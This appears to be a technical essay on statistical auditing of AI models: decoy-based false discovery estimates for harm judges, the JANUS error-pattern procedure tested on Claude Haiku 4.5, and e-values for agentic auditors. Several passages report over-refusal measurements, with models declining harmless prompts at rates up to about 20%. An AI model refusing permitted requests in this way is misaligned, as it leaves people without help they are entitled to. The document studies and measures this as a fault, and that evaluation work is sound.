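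Writing a separate decoy for each candidate matches the topics, but it can make the decoys score too low. The auditor doesn't know whether a candidate is harmful, so they might ask a model to rewrite it with anything harmful removed. If the candidate is a moderator's harmless report, the model will probably delete the quoted abuse, which is what raised the report's score. The harmless original then scores higher than its decoy much more than half the time.

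### The direction of the error

Suppose an audit with equal numbers of candidates and decoys produces 200 flags, and 9 decoys score above the same threshold. Harm is rare, so nearly all the candidates are harmless. Without the added 1 from the decoy formula, the estimated share of false flags is 9/200, or 4.5%. The true share depends on how often harmless real outputs pass the threshold compared with decoys:

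| Harmless real outputs pass | Expected false flags | True share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as often as decoys | 27 | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| As often as decoys | 9 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| A third as often as decoys | 3 | 1.5% | 4.5% |

The first row describes decoys that are too bland, which make a poor list look good. The last row describes decoys that are harder to tell apart from harmful outputs than real harmless ones are, which makes the auditor raise the threshold further than necessary and miss harm.

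Even a few decoys that are actually harmful can raise the estimate. If 10 of 1,000 decoys are harmful and the judge flags 9 of them, the number of flagged decoys in the example rises from 9 to 18 and the estimate doubles to 9%. Harmful examples in a real reference set also make the estimate conservative by raising it. Bland decoys lower the estimate, so if a set of them includes a few harmful ones, the two errors may cancel at one threshold but not at another.

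### Removing harmful decoys

Two automatic filters remove prompts from FakeHarm. The first, a safety classifier called WildGuard, removes those it judges harmful, and the second removes any that the target model did not answer helpfully. Both filters are reasonable for training data, but they would ruin a set of decoys by removing the ones the judge is most likely to flag wrongly. Filtering with a model other than the judge helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

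Human readers avoid this problem, but reading every decoy would cancel much of the saving. A random sample is not precise enough. Even if none of 300 sampled decoys is harmful, about 1% of all decoys could still be, which is enough to double the count in the example above. At a fixed threshold, the auditor can read less by checking only the decoys that score above it and subtracting the harmful ones from the count. In the example, that means reading 18 texts. If the auditor mixes these with real flags, reviewers will apply the same standard to both.

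Some decoys will still be hard to classify. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which generated matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, notes that some of its harmless prompts are borderline or could serve both good and bad purposes. The more closely a decoy resembles a confusing case, the less certain people can be that it is harmless.

### What over-refusal tests show about difficulty

Over-refusal tests measure how often a model declines harmless requests rather than how often a judge flags harmless outputs, but they show how much the result depends on the choice of harmless examples.

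*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) measures how often a model refuses prompts when it has a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to bypass its safeguards. Its test sets include ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions, and XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. *The Safety Operator* describes how wording changes the refusal rate for generated prompts. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports refusals of harmless "boundary" questions by topic.

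| Source | Easier harmless prompts | Refused | Harder harmless prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Prompt* | Science, mathematics and coding | 0.74% | XSTest | 15.56% |
| *The Safety Operator* | Requests with an explicit protective purpose | about 0% | Ambiguous requests with sensitive keywords | about 18–20% |
| *SSP-Bench* | Unethical behaviour | 2.5% | Hate and discrimination | 16.3% |

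In the first row, the same system's refusal rates differ by a factor of 21. Most of the XSTest refusals come from the model itself, which had a 12.22% refusal rate without the defence.

The second row shows that whoever generates a set of examples can choose how difficult it is. Models almost never refuse a request such as "Explain security measures to prevent...", so *The Safety Operator* generated its examples with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to avoid such phrases and to make the harmless prompt in each pair share sensitive keywords with the harmful one. This brought the refusal rate close to that of an existing benchmark. An auditor would need the rate to match that of harmless items in real traffic, which is unknown.

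The third row is a reason to match decoys to candidates by topic. If 80% of candidates concerned hate and 20% unethical behaviour, and the decoys had the opposite mix, the average refusal rates would be 13.5% for candidates and 5.3% for decoys, even if candidates and decoys on the same topic were equally difficult. *SSP-Bench* found that models that refuse harmful prompts more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.84. A set of decoys that suits one judge may therefore not suit a stricter one.

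*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares generated and human-written prompts more directly, though its prompts are sensitive queries about medical advice and self-harm, not harmless decoys. It tests four language models on three kinds of query: those from published human-written datasets, those a language model wrote from a generic request, and those from its own pipeline, which draws on a detailed list of topics and on published sources. The pipeline is meant to find failures, and its queries produced unsafe or inadequate answers up to five times as often as the human-written ones. They also produced such answers more often than the generic queries did, so even two generated sets on the same subject can't replace each other.

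Refusals can be much rarer on real traffic than on a difficult test set. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tests filters for Anthropic's model Claude, chose thresholds that would add at most 5 percentage points of refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the filters added 0.38 points. Using the OR-Bench limit to estimate the increase on real traffic would overstate it by a factor of 13. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry queries, so the average for all traffic would be too low for an audit of chemistry.

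*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) measures refusals on production traffic during the first week of deployment, which avoids having to imitate real users. Some of those refusals are correct, so the refusal rate is an upper bound on the share of traffic the filter wrongly refuses, but it doesn't measure the share of refusals that are wrong.

### Small differences become large above the threshold

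Even decoys with the right average score can fail where it matters. Suppose the scores of harmless real outputs and decoys both follow a normal distribution with the same mean, but the decoys' scores have a standard deviation 10% smaller. With the threshold measured in standard deviations of the real scores, the shares that pass are:

| Threshold above the mean | Harmless real outputs | Decoys | Ratio |
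|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 13.3% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.04% | 3.1 |

A 10% difference in spread is therefore enough to cause the threefold error in the earlier example. Rashid and colleagues note that simple synthetic datasets often lack variety, so generated text could easily have too narrow a spread.

Plotting the scores of decoys and real candidates together can reveal larger mismatches. König, Schork and Eisenacher (2024), in *Observations from the Proteomics Bench*, compared these scores for a standard sample run on mass spectrometers from 2015, 2019 and 2023. On the oldest instrument, the peaks for decoys and wrong matches overlapped almost perfectly. On the newer ones they did not, possibly because there were too few decoy sequences for poor-quality spectra. Decoys that work with one judge could similarly fail when a developer replaces that judge. But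 a plot of all scores mainly shows the bulk of the candidates, and the example above shows that a good match there is weak evidence of a good match among the few that score highest.

### How a judge comes to recognise decoys

A judge can treat decoys differently without identifying them as decoys, if it gives lower scores to text with the generator's habits. For example, the prompts in *The Safety Operator* are all 12 to 14 words long and phrased as direct commands, unlike real requests. Rashid and colleagues also cite research in which models favoured their own output. A similar preference might lead a judge from the same model family as the generator to rate the decoys as less harmful.

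*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* and *Safety for Whom?* both train models to answer harmless prompts that look dangerous. A judge trained the same way would probably give low scores to similar decoys but still give high scores to real harmless outputs that confuse it in other ways. Even choosing a threshold on a test set can make the set unsuitable for later evaluation. *Constitutional Classifiers* selected thresholds that kept refusals on OR-Bench within a limit, so OR-Bench is no longer an independent test of those filters.

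Proteomics has the clearest evidence of this problem. Researchers often improve the ranking of matches with a model that learns to separate correct from incorrect ones, using decoys as examples of incorrect matches. Granholm, Noble and Käll (2012), in *A cross-validation scheme for machine learning algorithms in shotgun proteomics*, tested one such program, Percolator, on 100 simulated datasets, each with 2,500 real and 2,500 decoy matches. Every match had 50 random features, only one of which distinguished the 1,000 correct matches from the rest. When Percolator trained on the same decoys that it used to estimate errors, it reported too many matches as significant, because it had learned accidental details of those decoys and scored them too low. The problem almost disappeared when Percolator trained on two thirds of the data and scored the remaining third, rotating until it had scored everything.

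A more flexible model can learn more of these details. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing proteomic discovery through optimized multi-stage scoring and deep learning-enhanced open search*, replaced a linear model with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They report that XGBoost fits "subtle decoy-specific patterns", which makes the estimated false discovery rate too low. They therefore train on half of the decoys and keep the other half hidden for the estimate, counting each hidden decoy twice. Freestone, Noble and Keich (2024), in *A semi-supervised framework for diverse multiple hypothesis testing scenarios*, use a random split of this kind and prove that it controls the false discovery rate.

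An auditor can do the same by keeping the decoys for the estimate separate from those used to adjust the judge's instructions. But this split protects only against learning particular decoys. If all the decoys share a style that real outputs lack, the held-out ones will also score too low. The proof by Freestone and colleagues assumes that no information available to the model makes a true null more likely to be a target win than a decoy win, beyond a known limit. Granholm and colleagues warn that every feature must be very similar in decoys and wrong matches. This is easier to achieve when the model's input is a few dozen numbers about each match than when a language model judges the whole text, including all the stylistic patterns left by the generator.

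### Adding a small set of real examples

A few real examples can limit the damage from poor synthetic ones. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Maor Lotan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for conformal prediction, which uses reference scores to produce a list of possible labels that includes the correct one at a chosen rate. In one experiment on labeling photographs, the chosen rate was 95%. The researchers had 15 real photographs of each kind of object and 1,000 images of each generated by Stable Diffusion.

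With only the generated images as references, the lists fell short of the 95% target for some kinds of object. Generated Siberian huskies, for example, differed substantially from real ones, while generated lighters were a closer match. With only the 15 photographs, the lists met the target but were useless because they had to include every label. A list can leave out labels and still carry a 95% guarantee only if there are at least 19 references.

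Synthetic references matched the 90% target better in an experiment on medical spending, but the "synthetic" data came from real people in an earlier round of the same survey. The result supports reusing earlier harmless outputs more than generating new ones.

The combined method takes its cutoff from the generated images' scores but keeps it within limits set by the real photographs' scores. With 15 photographs and the experiment's settings, the cutoff can't be below the highest real score. A new photograph has at most a 1 in 16 chance of scoring higher than all 15, so the list includes the correct label at least 15 times in 16, or about 94% of the time, however bad the generated images are.

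The same calculation can set an audit's threshold. An auditor using only real references needs 999 of them to aim for a false positive rate of 0.1%. With the same settings and 10,000 synthetic negatives, about 225 real references would be enough, but with fewer the method would flag nothing. The threshold would be the score that 0.1% of the synthetic negatives exceed, or the highest score among the real references if that is higher. If the synthetic negatives scored far lower than real ones, the false positive rate could reach about 0.44%.

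*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets the user limit this risk. The method runs a test three times: on the real data at a strict limit α, on the real data at a looser limit α + ε, and on the real and synthetic data together at α. It flags a candidate if the first test does, or if both of the others do. The error rate can't exceed α + ε, whatever the quality of the synthetic data.

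For rare harms, ε must be large compared with α. With 199 real references, the smallest conformal p-value is 0.5%, so an auditor aiming for 0.1% would have to accept a worst case of at least 0.5%. When an auditor tests many candidates at once, the method limits the chance of making at least one false flag, or at least some other fixed number of them, but does not directly control the false discovery rate.

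### Comparing decoys with confirmed false flags

Flagged texts that reviewers have found harmless are the best evidence of what a decoy should look like. An auditor can mix them with an equal number of decoys that also scored above the threshold, train a classifier on part of the mixture to tell the two apart, and test it on the rest. Accuracy of about 50% means the classifier has found no difference. If accuracy is 90%, the auditor can look for the cause, such as length, stock phrases or a missing topic, and revise the decoys. Granholm and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for proteomics, using samples whose proteins are known so that researchers can identify the wrong matches.

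With only 60 texts to classify, a score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from 38% to 62%. A high score may not indicate a problem, since the classifier might rely on punctuation that has no effect on the judge. And a score of 50% doesn't show that the decoy count is right. If crime fiction is three times as common in real traffic as among the decoys, the decoys that pass the threshold could look just like the false flags but there could be only a third as many of them.

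### Estimating r and rescaling the count

To correct for such a difference, the auditor needs the decoy method's ratio r, the number of decoys that pass for each false flag. If reviewers check all 200 flags in the earlier example and find 27 false ones, r is 9/27, or 1/3. In later audits, the auditor divides the number of decoys that pass by r, so each one counts as three false flags.

The reviewers have already measured the share of false flags in the first audit, so rescaling is useful only for later ones. Unlike a fixed error rate, the rescaled estimate can adjust to changes in prevalence. Suppose the number of harmful outputs halves the next month while the harmless traffic stays the same. The 173 correct flags fall to about 86, and the 27 false ones remain, so about 24% of the flags are now false, up from 13.5%. The audit should again produce about 9 decoys above the threshold, which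 rescale to 27 false flags among 113, or 24%.

Proteomics researchers already use such corrections. Lee and colleagues compared five ways of constructing decoys. For yeast, all five gave nearly the same number of matches at a 1% limit. For human proteins, where 77% of the peptides in the database were duplicates, shuffling produced more than four distinct decoys for each distinct real peptide, so the lists of matches were 6–9% shorter than with reversed sequences. Dividing the number of decoy matches by the ratio of decoys to real peptides lengthened the lists by 8–13%.

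One of their corrections calculates the ratio from each spectrum's fifth-best match, because that match is almost certainly wrong. An auditor could similarly estimate the ratio without labelling anything, by comparing decoys with low-scoring outputs, nearly all of which are harmless. But the ratio may differ at high scores. In the normal-distribution example, harmless outputs passed 1.2 times as often as decoys at the lowest threshold and 3.1 times as often at the highest. The auditor therefore needs labelled flags from above the threshold.

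An r based on 9 decoys and 27 false flags is also imprecise. If the counts vary independently by chance, the 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 6.4 false flags per decoy. Generating ten times as many decoys, and counting each as a tenth of a decoy, would narrow the interval to about 2.0 to 4.6. Narrowing it much further would require reviewing more flags.

To guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate instead of only estimating the rate, Freestone and colleagues require an upper limit on the chance that a true null beats its decoy, one that holds for every true null. An average r doesn't provide this. If harmless crime fiction beats its decoys nine times out of ten and harmless medical advice does so half the time, an average r will be too low for crime fiction and too high for medical advice. An auditor can estimate r separately for each topic, but each estimate needs its own reviewed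 flags and must be redone whenever the judge, threshold or generator changes.

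## Decoys for patterns in where a model fails

Generated decoys may differ from real text in ways that nobody notices. An auditor looking for patterns in a model's failures can avoid this by shuffling labels on real examples, such as "long" and "not long" on a set of questions. The questions, the failures and the number of "long" labels stay the same.

JANUS, a procedure that Repantis and colleagues introduced in June 2026, uses such decoys to decide which error patterns to report. They tested it on wrong answers to questions, not on harmful outputs.

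### How JANUS works

In one of their audits, each of 160 questions asks for a renewal code in a document full of linked tables. Some questions take a single lookup, from a project to its code. Others take three, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. The procedure has seven steps:

1. List L yes/no properties of the questions, such as "needs a long chain of lookups", before looking at the errors.
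2. Split the examples at random into a discovery set and a holdout set, here 80 questions each.
3. For each property, calculate the error rate in the discovery set among examples with the property, and subtract the error rate among those without it.
4. Make K decoys. For each one, pick a property at random, shuffle its labels among the discovery examples and calculate the difference again.
5. For a given threshold, count the real properties (R) and the decoys (D) whose difference is at least that large in either direction. The estimated false discovery proportion is (L/K) × D/R.
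6. Find the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10%, and select every property that reaches it.
7. Recalculate the difference for each selected property on the holdout set. Confirm the property if the same group still has the higher error rate and the difference is at least 10 percentage points.

D/K is the share of decoys that reach the threshold, so multiplying it by L estimates how many unrelated properties would reach it by chance. With L = 10 properties and K = 200 decoys, each decoy that reaches the threshold adds 0.05 to the estimated number of false selections. JANUS could select six properties with up to 12 decoys reaching the threshold, because 12 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is a tenth of six.

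Geneticists use a similar estimate. *Identification of significant features in DNA microarray data* (2013) describes dividing the average number of genes that pass a test in shuffled data by the number that pass in the real data. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (2011) shuffles the outcomes instead of the properties, which preserves the overlaps among patterns. JANUS loses those overlaps because it shuffles each property separately. Repantis and colleagues show that losing the overlaps doesn't change the average number of chance selections at a fixed threshold, though it can change how much that number varies.

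### Three audits of Claude Haiku 4.5

All three audits tested Claude Haiku 4.5. MuSiQue is a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs.

| Audit | Examples | Wrong answers | Properties | Decoys | Confirmed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 160 | 58 | 10 | 200 | 6 |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 66 | 7 | 100 | 0 |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 59 | 41 | 100 | 0 |

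In the first audit, the error rate was 65% on questions with long chains and 7.5% on the rest. Five of the six confirmed patterns involve long chains, so they are closer to one finding than to five. The sixth is a lower error rate when the needed rows are near the ends of the tables. The researchers had built the long chains into the questions, so the audit tests whether JANUS can recover a strong known pattern, not whether it can find an unknown one.

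The list of confirmed patterns also depends on how the answers are randomly split. Over 200 splits of the same answers, JANUS confirmed the long-chain pattern every time, but it confirmed the least stable of the six patterns only 132 times. It confirmed nothing in 197 of the MuSiQue splits and 194 of the LongBench v2 splits. SliceLine, a program that searches for groups with high error rates, found groups in LongBench v2 with error rates of 85–93%, but nobody knows whether those groups reflect real patterns.

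Repantis and colleagues also calculated a permutation p-value for each property. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a 10% limit selected the same six properties in the first audit and none in the others. With a 5% limit, it selected two. An uncorrected cutoff of 0.05 selected four. This is fewer than Benjamini-Hochberg selected at 10%, because that procedure's cutoff rises to 0.06 when it selects six of ten properties. All of these selections passed the holdout check. Decoys therefore had no advantage in these audits, and an auditor with a fixed list of properties can use permutation p-values instead.

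### What the audits could have missed

To measure power, Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes with one real pattern. Half of the examples had the property, and the error rate on the other half was 40%.

| Simulated audit | Confirmed when the true difference is 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Difference needed for about 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
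| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

A 36-point difference means an error rate of 76% with the property and 40% without it. The two audits that confirmed no patterns could easily have missed some that a developer would want to fix.

Repantis and colleagues give an approximation for the number of holdout examples needed:

n ≈ z² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π)] / (δ − c)².

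Here p₁ and p₀ are the error rates with and without the property, π is the share of examples that have it, δ is the true difference, and c is the minimum difference for confirmation. For an 80% chance of passing, z is 0.84. If the error rates are 55% and 40% and half of the examples have the property, the holdout set needs about 280 examples. If only a tenth have it, the set needs about 780. These figures cover only the holdout check, and a real pattern also has to pass the discovery stage. A true difference of exactly 10 points would pass the holdout check only about half the time, however large the sample.

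An audit for rare harms would need a lower minimum difference. If harmful answers rise from 1% to 3% when a question has some property, the rate triples, but the difference is only 2 points, well below 10. The usual approximation for comparing two proportions gives a sample size of about 1,500 outputs to detect that increase with 80% power, half of them answers to questions with the property. This assumes a single test at the 5% level, with no correction for testing many properties.

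### Why 100 decoys were too few

Repantis and colleagues measured false selections by shuffling the errors 50,000 times and drawing new decoys each time. Shuffling removed any real link between the errors and the properties, so every selection was false. The false discovery rate therefore equals the chance of selecting at least one property.

| Audit | Benjamini-Hochberg selects something | And confirms it | JANUS selects something | And confirms it |
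|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

Both methods had a limit of 10%, but JANUS reached 23.0% on LongBench v2. Repantis and colleagues do not derive this figure, but a short calculation that is not from their paper explains most of it.

If the largest difference belongs to a real property, JANUS can set the threshold at that difference. No decoy reaches it, so D and the estimate are both zero and JANUS selects the property. When no property is linked to the errors, the 41 real differences and 100 decoy differences are roughly exchangeable, so each of the 141 is about equally likely to be the largest. The chance that the largest belongs to a real property is therefore about 41/141, or 29%.

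More decoys make it harder for a real property to come first. But each decoy also counts for less, so JANUS eventually tolerates one or two above the top property. With 1,000 decoys, two decoys above it give an estimate of 41/1,000 × 2, or 8.2%, which is still within the limit. The chance that the top property has at most two decoys above it is

1 − (1000/1041) × (999/1040) × (998/1039) = 11%.

The same calculation for other numbers of decoys can be compared with the measured rates:

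| Decoys | Number allowed above the top property | Calculated chance that it passes | Measured chance of any selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0 | 50% | 40.4% |
| 100 | 0 | 29% | 22.6% |
| 200 | 0 | 17% | 14.1% |
| 500 | 1 | 15% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 11% | 9.8% |

The measured figure for 100 decoys differs slightly from the 23.0% above because it comes from a separate set of simulations. Two things probably make the measured rates lower than the calculated ones. With only 55 discovery examples, many differences are tied, and a decoy that ties with the top property counts against it. The real properties also overlap, so their large chance differences tend to occur in the same simulations.

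Treating a count of zero as an error rate of zero is an old mistake in genetics. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives an example with 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 shuffles. If the p-value is the share of shuffles that match or beat the real result, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even when no gene has any effect. No correction for multiple testing can remove them, because zero is below every cutoff. The added 1 in a conformal p-value prevents this by keeping the p-value above zero.

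Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, study the estimate that conformal tests use. With JANUS's decoys as the references, it is

estimated FDP = L/(K + 1) × (D + 1)/R.

As with conformal tests, the FDR then stays within the limit if the decoys and true nulls are exchangeable and independent of the real patterns. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a single property that beats every decoy now has an estimated FDR of 41/101, or 41%, so JANUS would not select it. At least five properties would have to beat every decoy. If the 141 differences were exchangeable, five or more properties would do so about 0.2% of the time.

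The drawback is again a minimum number of selections, so an audit with only one real pattern could never find it. A single property can pass at 10% only if the auditor uses at least 409 decoys, because 41/410 is 10%. With 1,000 decoys and no real patterns, the bounds that Mary and Roquain prove put the FDR between 8.2% and 10%. Shuffling labels requires no new answers from the model, so the auditor has little reason to stop at 100 decoys.

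The holdout check removed roughly two thirds of the false selections. It is a weak test because an unrelated property shared by half of 60 holdout examples has about a 22% chance of showing a difference of at least 10 points in the required direction. It also doesn't necessarily lower the share of findings that are wrong. If discovery selects 18 real patterns and 2 false ones, and the check removes 10 real patterns with small effects and 1 false one, the false share rises from 10% to 11%.

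### Rare properties in a shared pool

The added 1 doesn't make properties of different sizes comparable. The LongBench v2 audit included properties that might apply to as few as three of the 55 discovery examples. If about half of all answers are wrong, those three will be all wrong or all right by chance about 24% of the time, giving a difference of more than 50 points. For a property that half of the examples have, a chance difference that large occurs less than once in 1,000 audits. JANUS compares both properties with the same pool of decoys, so it is too lenient with the rare one and too strict with the common one.

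He and colleagues warn that pooling shuffled results in this way can produce invalid p-values. They may still be valid on average over all the true nulls, which would make them the compound p-values described earlier. With enough decoys, JANUS amounts to applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to p-values of this kind. Barber and Samworth (2025) prove in *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* that if the tests are independent, the FDR is then at most 1.93 times the limit, or about 19% for a limit of 10%. If there are also no real patterns, it is at most 12%. But properties of the same questions aren't independent, and without independence the worst-case bound for 41 tests is 43%. The 9.8% measured with 1,000 decoys suggests that the LongBench v2 properties are far from that worst case.

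Even when a procedure controls the average share of false findings, a particular finding can be much less reliable. In *A Local False Discovery Rate Framework for Compound p-values*, Zhu, Barber and Ignatiadis (2026) cite a result that the last finding on a Benjamini-Hochberg list can be false up to 30% of the time when the false discovery rate is limited to 5%, even if each p-value is valid individually. They explain that compound p-values make this worse. An auditor who plans to act on one pattern should therefore compare it only with shuffles of its own labels. An ordinary permutation p-value does this, as does the competition method of He and colleagues, though their proof requires independent tests.

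### Related prompts

Shuffling assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that any example could equally well have had any label. Groups of related prompts violate this assumption. Suppose an auditor writes 20 prompts and makes 10 paraphrases of each, and the model fails on either all 10 paraphrases of a prompt or none. If the property is also the same for all paraphrases of a prompt, the audit has only 20 independent observations. But shuffling labels among all 200 examples can give paraphrases of the same prompt different labels, so the difference varies across decoys as if there were 200 independent observations.

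If the model fails on 10 of the 20 groups and 10 groups have the property, a difference of 20 points or more occurs in about 0.7% of decoys, but a real property unrelated to the failures produces a difference that large about 66% of the time. Adding more decoys doesn't help, because they all come from the wrong distribution.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage, and warns that published confidence intervals for such tests are probably too narrow. It recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups instead of single items. A pattern audit can do the equivalent by shuffling the property among whole groups, but this has little statistical power when there are very few groups. If three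 of six groups have the property, there are only 20 ways to assign it, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that standard confidence intervals fail in small evaluations with grouped questions.

The auditor also has to keep each group on one side of the split. If five paraphrases of a prompt are in the discovery set and five in the holdout set, a chance pattern will reappear in the holdout set and seem confirmed.

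### Association and cause

A property can be linked to errors only because it occurs together with another property. In the first audit, for example, JANUS confirmed the property "long chain and flattened tables", where flattened means that the table's rows appear as running text. The error rate was 57.5% on these questions and 29.2% on all others. Flattened tables don't explain this gap, because the published rates imply that long-chain questions with ordinary tables had an even higher error rate, 72.5%. The rate on all other questions was low because most of them had short chains.

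The auditor can check for a suspected confounder by shuffling labels only among examples that are alike in that respect. Here that would mean comparing flattened and ordinary tables only among long-chain questions. This works only for confounders the auditor has thought of and recorded. To test for a cause, the auditor can change only one property of a prompt and see whether the model's failure rate changes.

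### When the outcome is a harm flag

Repantis and colleagues scored the answers against known correct answers. An audit for harm usually relies on a judge, whose mistakes can create patterns of their own. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on examples with and without the property, then

measured difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which therefore shrinks every difference to 85% of its true size. This reduces power but doesn't create false patterns.

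Error rates that differ between the groups are a bigger problem. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful on both medical and other questions, and the judge catches 90% of them, but it wrongly flags 6% of harmless medical answers and only 1% of other harmless answers. The judge will then flag about 6.8% of medical answers and 1.9% of the rest. Permutation tests and shuffled decoys won't rule out this pattern, because medical questions really are associated with flags, though not with harm. The pattern will also reappear in the holdout set, because the same judge scores both sets. As *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out, a judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its errors preserve, inflate or reverse a particular difference.

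Judges make different mistakes on different kinds of text. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), an automated harm grader made 233 false positives, 143 of them on safe text that contained words associated with harm, crisis support, romance or refusals. Of its 76 misses, 63 involved educational or explanatory framing. An audit using this grader could therefore overreport harm in discussions of violence and underreport it in texts presented as lessons. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that the consistency of safety judges can also vary with a text's language and style, both properties an auditor might well want to test.

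To separate harm from judge error, reviewers have to label samples of flags from both groups. In the medical example, they would find that about 87% of the medical flags and 52% of the others are false. Multiplying each flag rate by its share of correct flags gives 0.9% in both groups, and the pattern disappears. This correction assumes that the judge misses the same share of harm in each group, which would be untrue of a judge that overlooks harm in educational text.

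## Audits that write their own hypotheses

JANUS selects from a list of properties that the auditor wrote before looking at the errors. A language model acting as the auditor can instead propose a pattern, query the target model, read the answers and decide whether to gather more evidence or try another idea. Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this behaviour discovery. They define a behaviour discovery algorithm as one that receives a target model, a query budget and a family of null hypotheses, and returns the null hypotheses it rejects within that budget. Each rejection counts as a discovered behaviour.

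### Why a correction for a fixed list fails

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure takes p-values from a set of tests that the auditor chose in advance. An agent bases its hypotheses on answers it has already seen, so if it tested them on the same answers, it would treat chance patterns as evidence. Testing them on answers to new queries solves that problem but leaves three others.

- The agent decides when to stop. If it runs three fresh batches on a true null and reports the lowest p-value, the chance of a value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%.
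- Its hypotheses overlap. A model that writes short recipes for stews probably does the same for soups. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that procedures based on p-values control the FDR only under certain kinds of dependence, unless the auditor accepts a higher limit.
- The number of hypotheses depends on the results. An agent with clear results may test 25 hypotheses on the same budget that another agent spends on five.

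### E-values as bets against the null

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the candidate is a true null. Large values are evidence against the null. One way to get an e-value is to bet against the null.

Suppose an auditor is testing the null hypothesis that a model exceeds 100 words in at most 20% of its summaries, and suspects the true rate is 40%. The auditor starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis. Each long summary multiplies the money by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each short one multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. At a true rate of 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the bet is fair. At lower rates the auditor loses money on average. If 12 of 30 summaries are long, the auditor ends with 2¹² × 0.75¹⁸, or about $23. If only 6 are long, the auditor ends with about 6 cents.

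Madras and colleagues instead convert the p-value from each batch of queries with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the auditor chooses beforehand. Smaller values of κ make more aggressive bets. With κ = 1/2, the formula is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, 0.25 becomes 1, and 1 becomes 0.5. If p is uniform, as it is for a true null, these e-values average exactly 1.

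The auditor can multiply e-values from successive batches, as long as each e-value averages at most 1 for a true null, given everything that came before. If three batches each have a p-value of 0.01, which converts to an e-value of 5, the product is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. For a true null, the running product still averages at most 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 50 is at most 1 in 50, even if the agent uses earlier results to decide when to stop.

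### The e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure called eBH. With K hypotheses and an FDR limit of α, it finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(αk), then flags the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. With a limit of 10% and room for 20 hypotheses, the requirements are:

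| Number of flags | E-value that each flag needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 |

The proof is short, and *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a version of it. If eBH flags R hypotheses, every flagged e-value e is at least K/(αR), which means that 1/R is at most αe/K. Each false flag adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, so

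FDP ≤ (α/K) × (sum of the true nulls' e-values).

Each of those e-values averages at most 1, so the FDR is at most α times the share of hypotheses that are true nulls. This bound holds even when hypotheses overlap, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages however the e-values depend on one another.

This generality reduces power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* reports that the e-BH procedure often achieves an FDR far below its limit. In the example above, Benjamini-Hochberg would flag four hypotheses if their p-values were all at most 0.02. For e-BH to flag the same four, each would need an e-value of 50, which a single test with κ = 1/2 gives only if its p-value is at most 0.0001.

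The last step of the proof also treats K as a fixed number. Suppose all of an agent's hypotheses are true nulls, and the agent stops as soon as eBH, applied to the hypotheses tested so far, would flag one. Let the e-value of the k-th hypothesis be 10k with probability 1/(10k) and zero otherwise, so its mean is 1. The agent flags the first hypothesis with probability 1/10, the second with probability 1/20 if it gets that far, and so on. If the agent tests up to 20 hypotheses, the chance of a false flag is 31%, above the 10% limit.

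The simplest remedy is to set K in advance to the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. But if K is 30 and the agent tests only 10, every flag needs an e-value three times as large as it would with K = 10.

### How often unaided auditors are wrong

Madras and colleagues tested five ways of using a language model as an auditor without statistical tests:

- Self-report asks the target model to describe its own behaviour.
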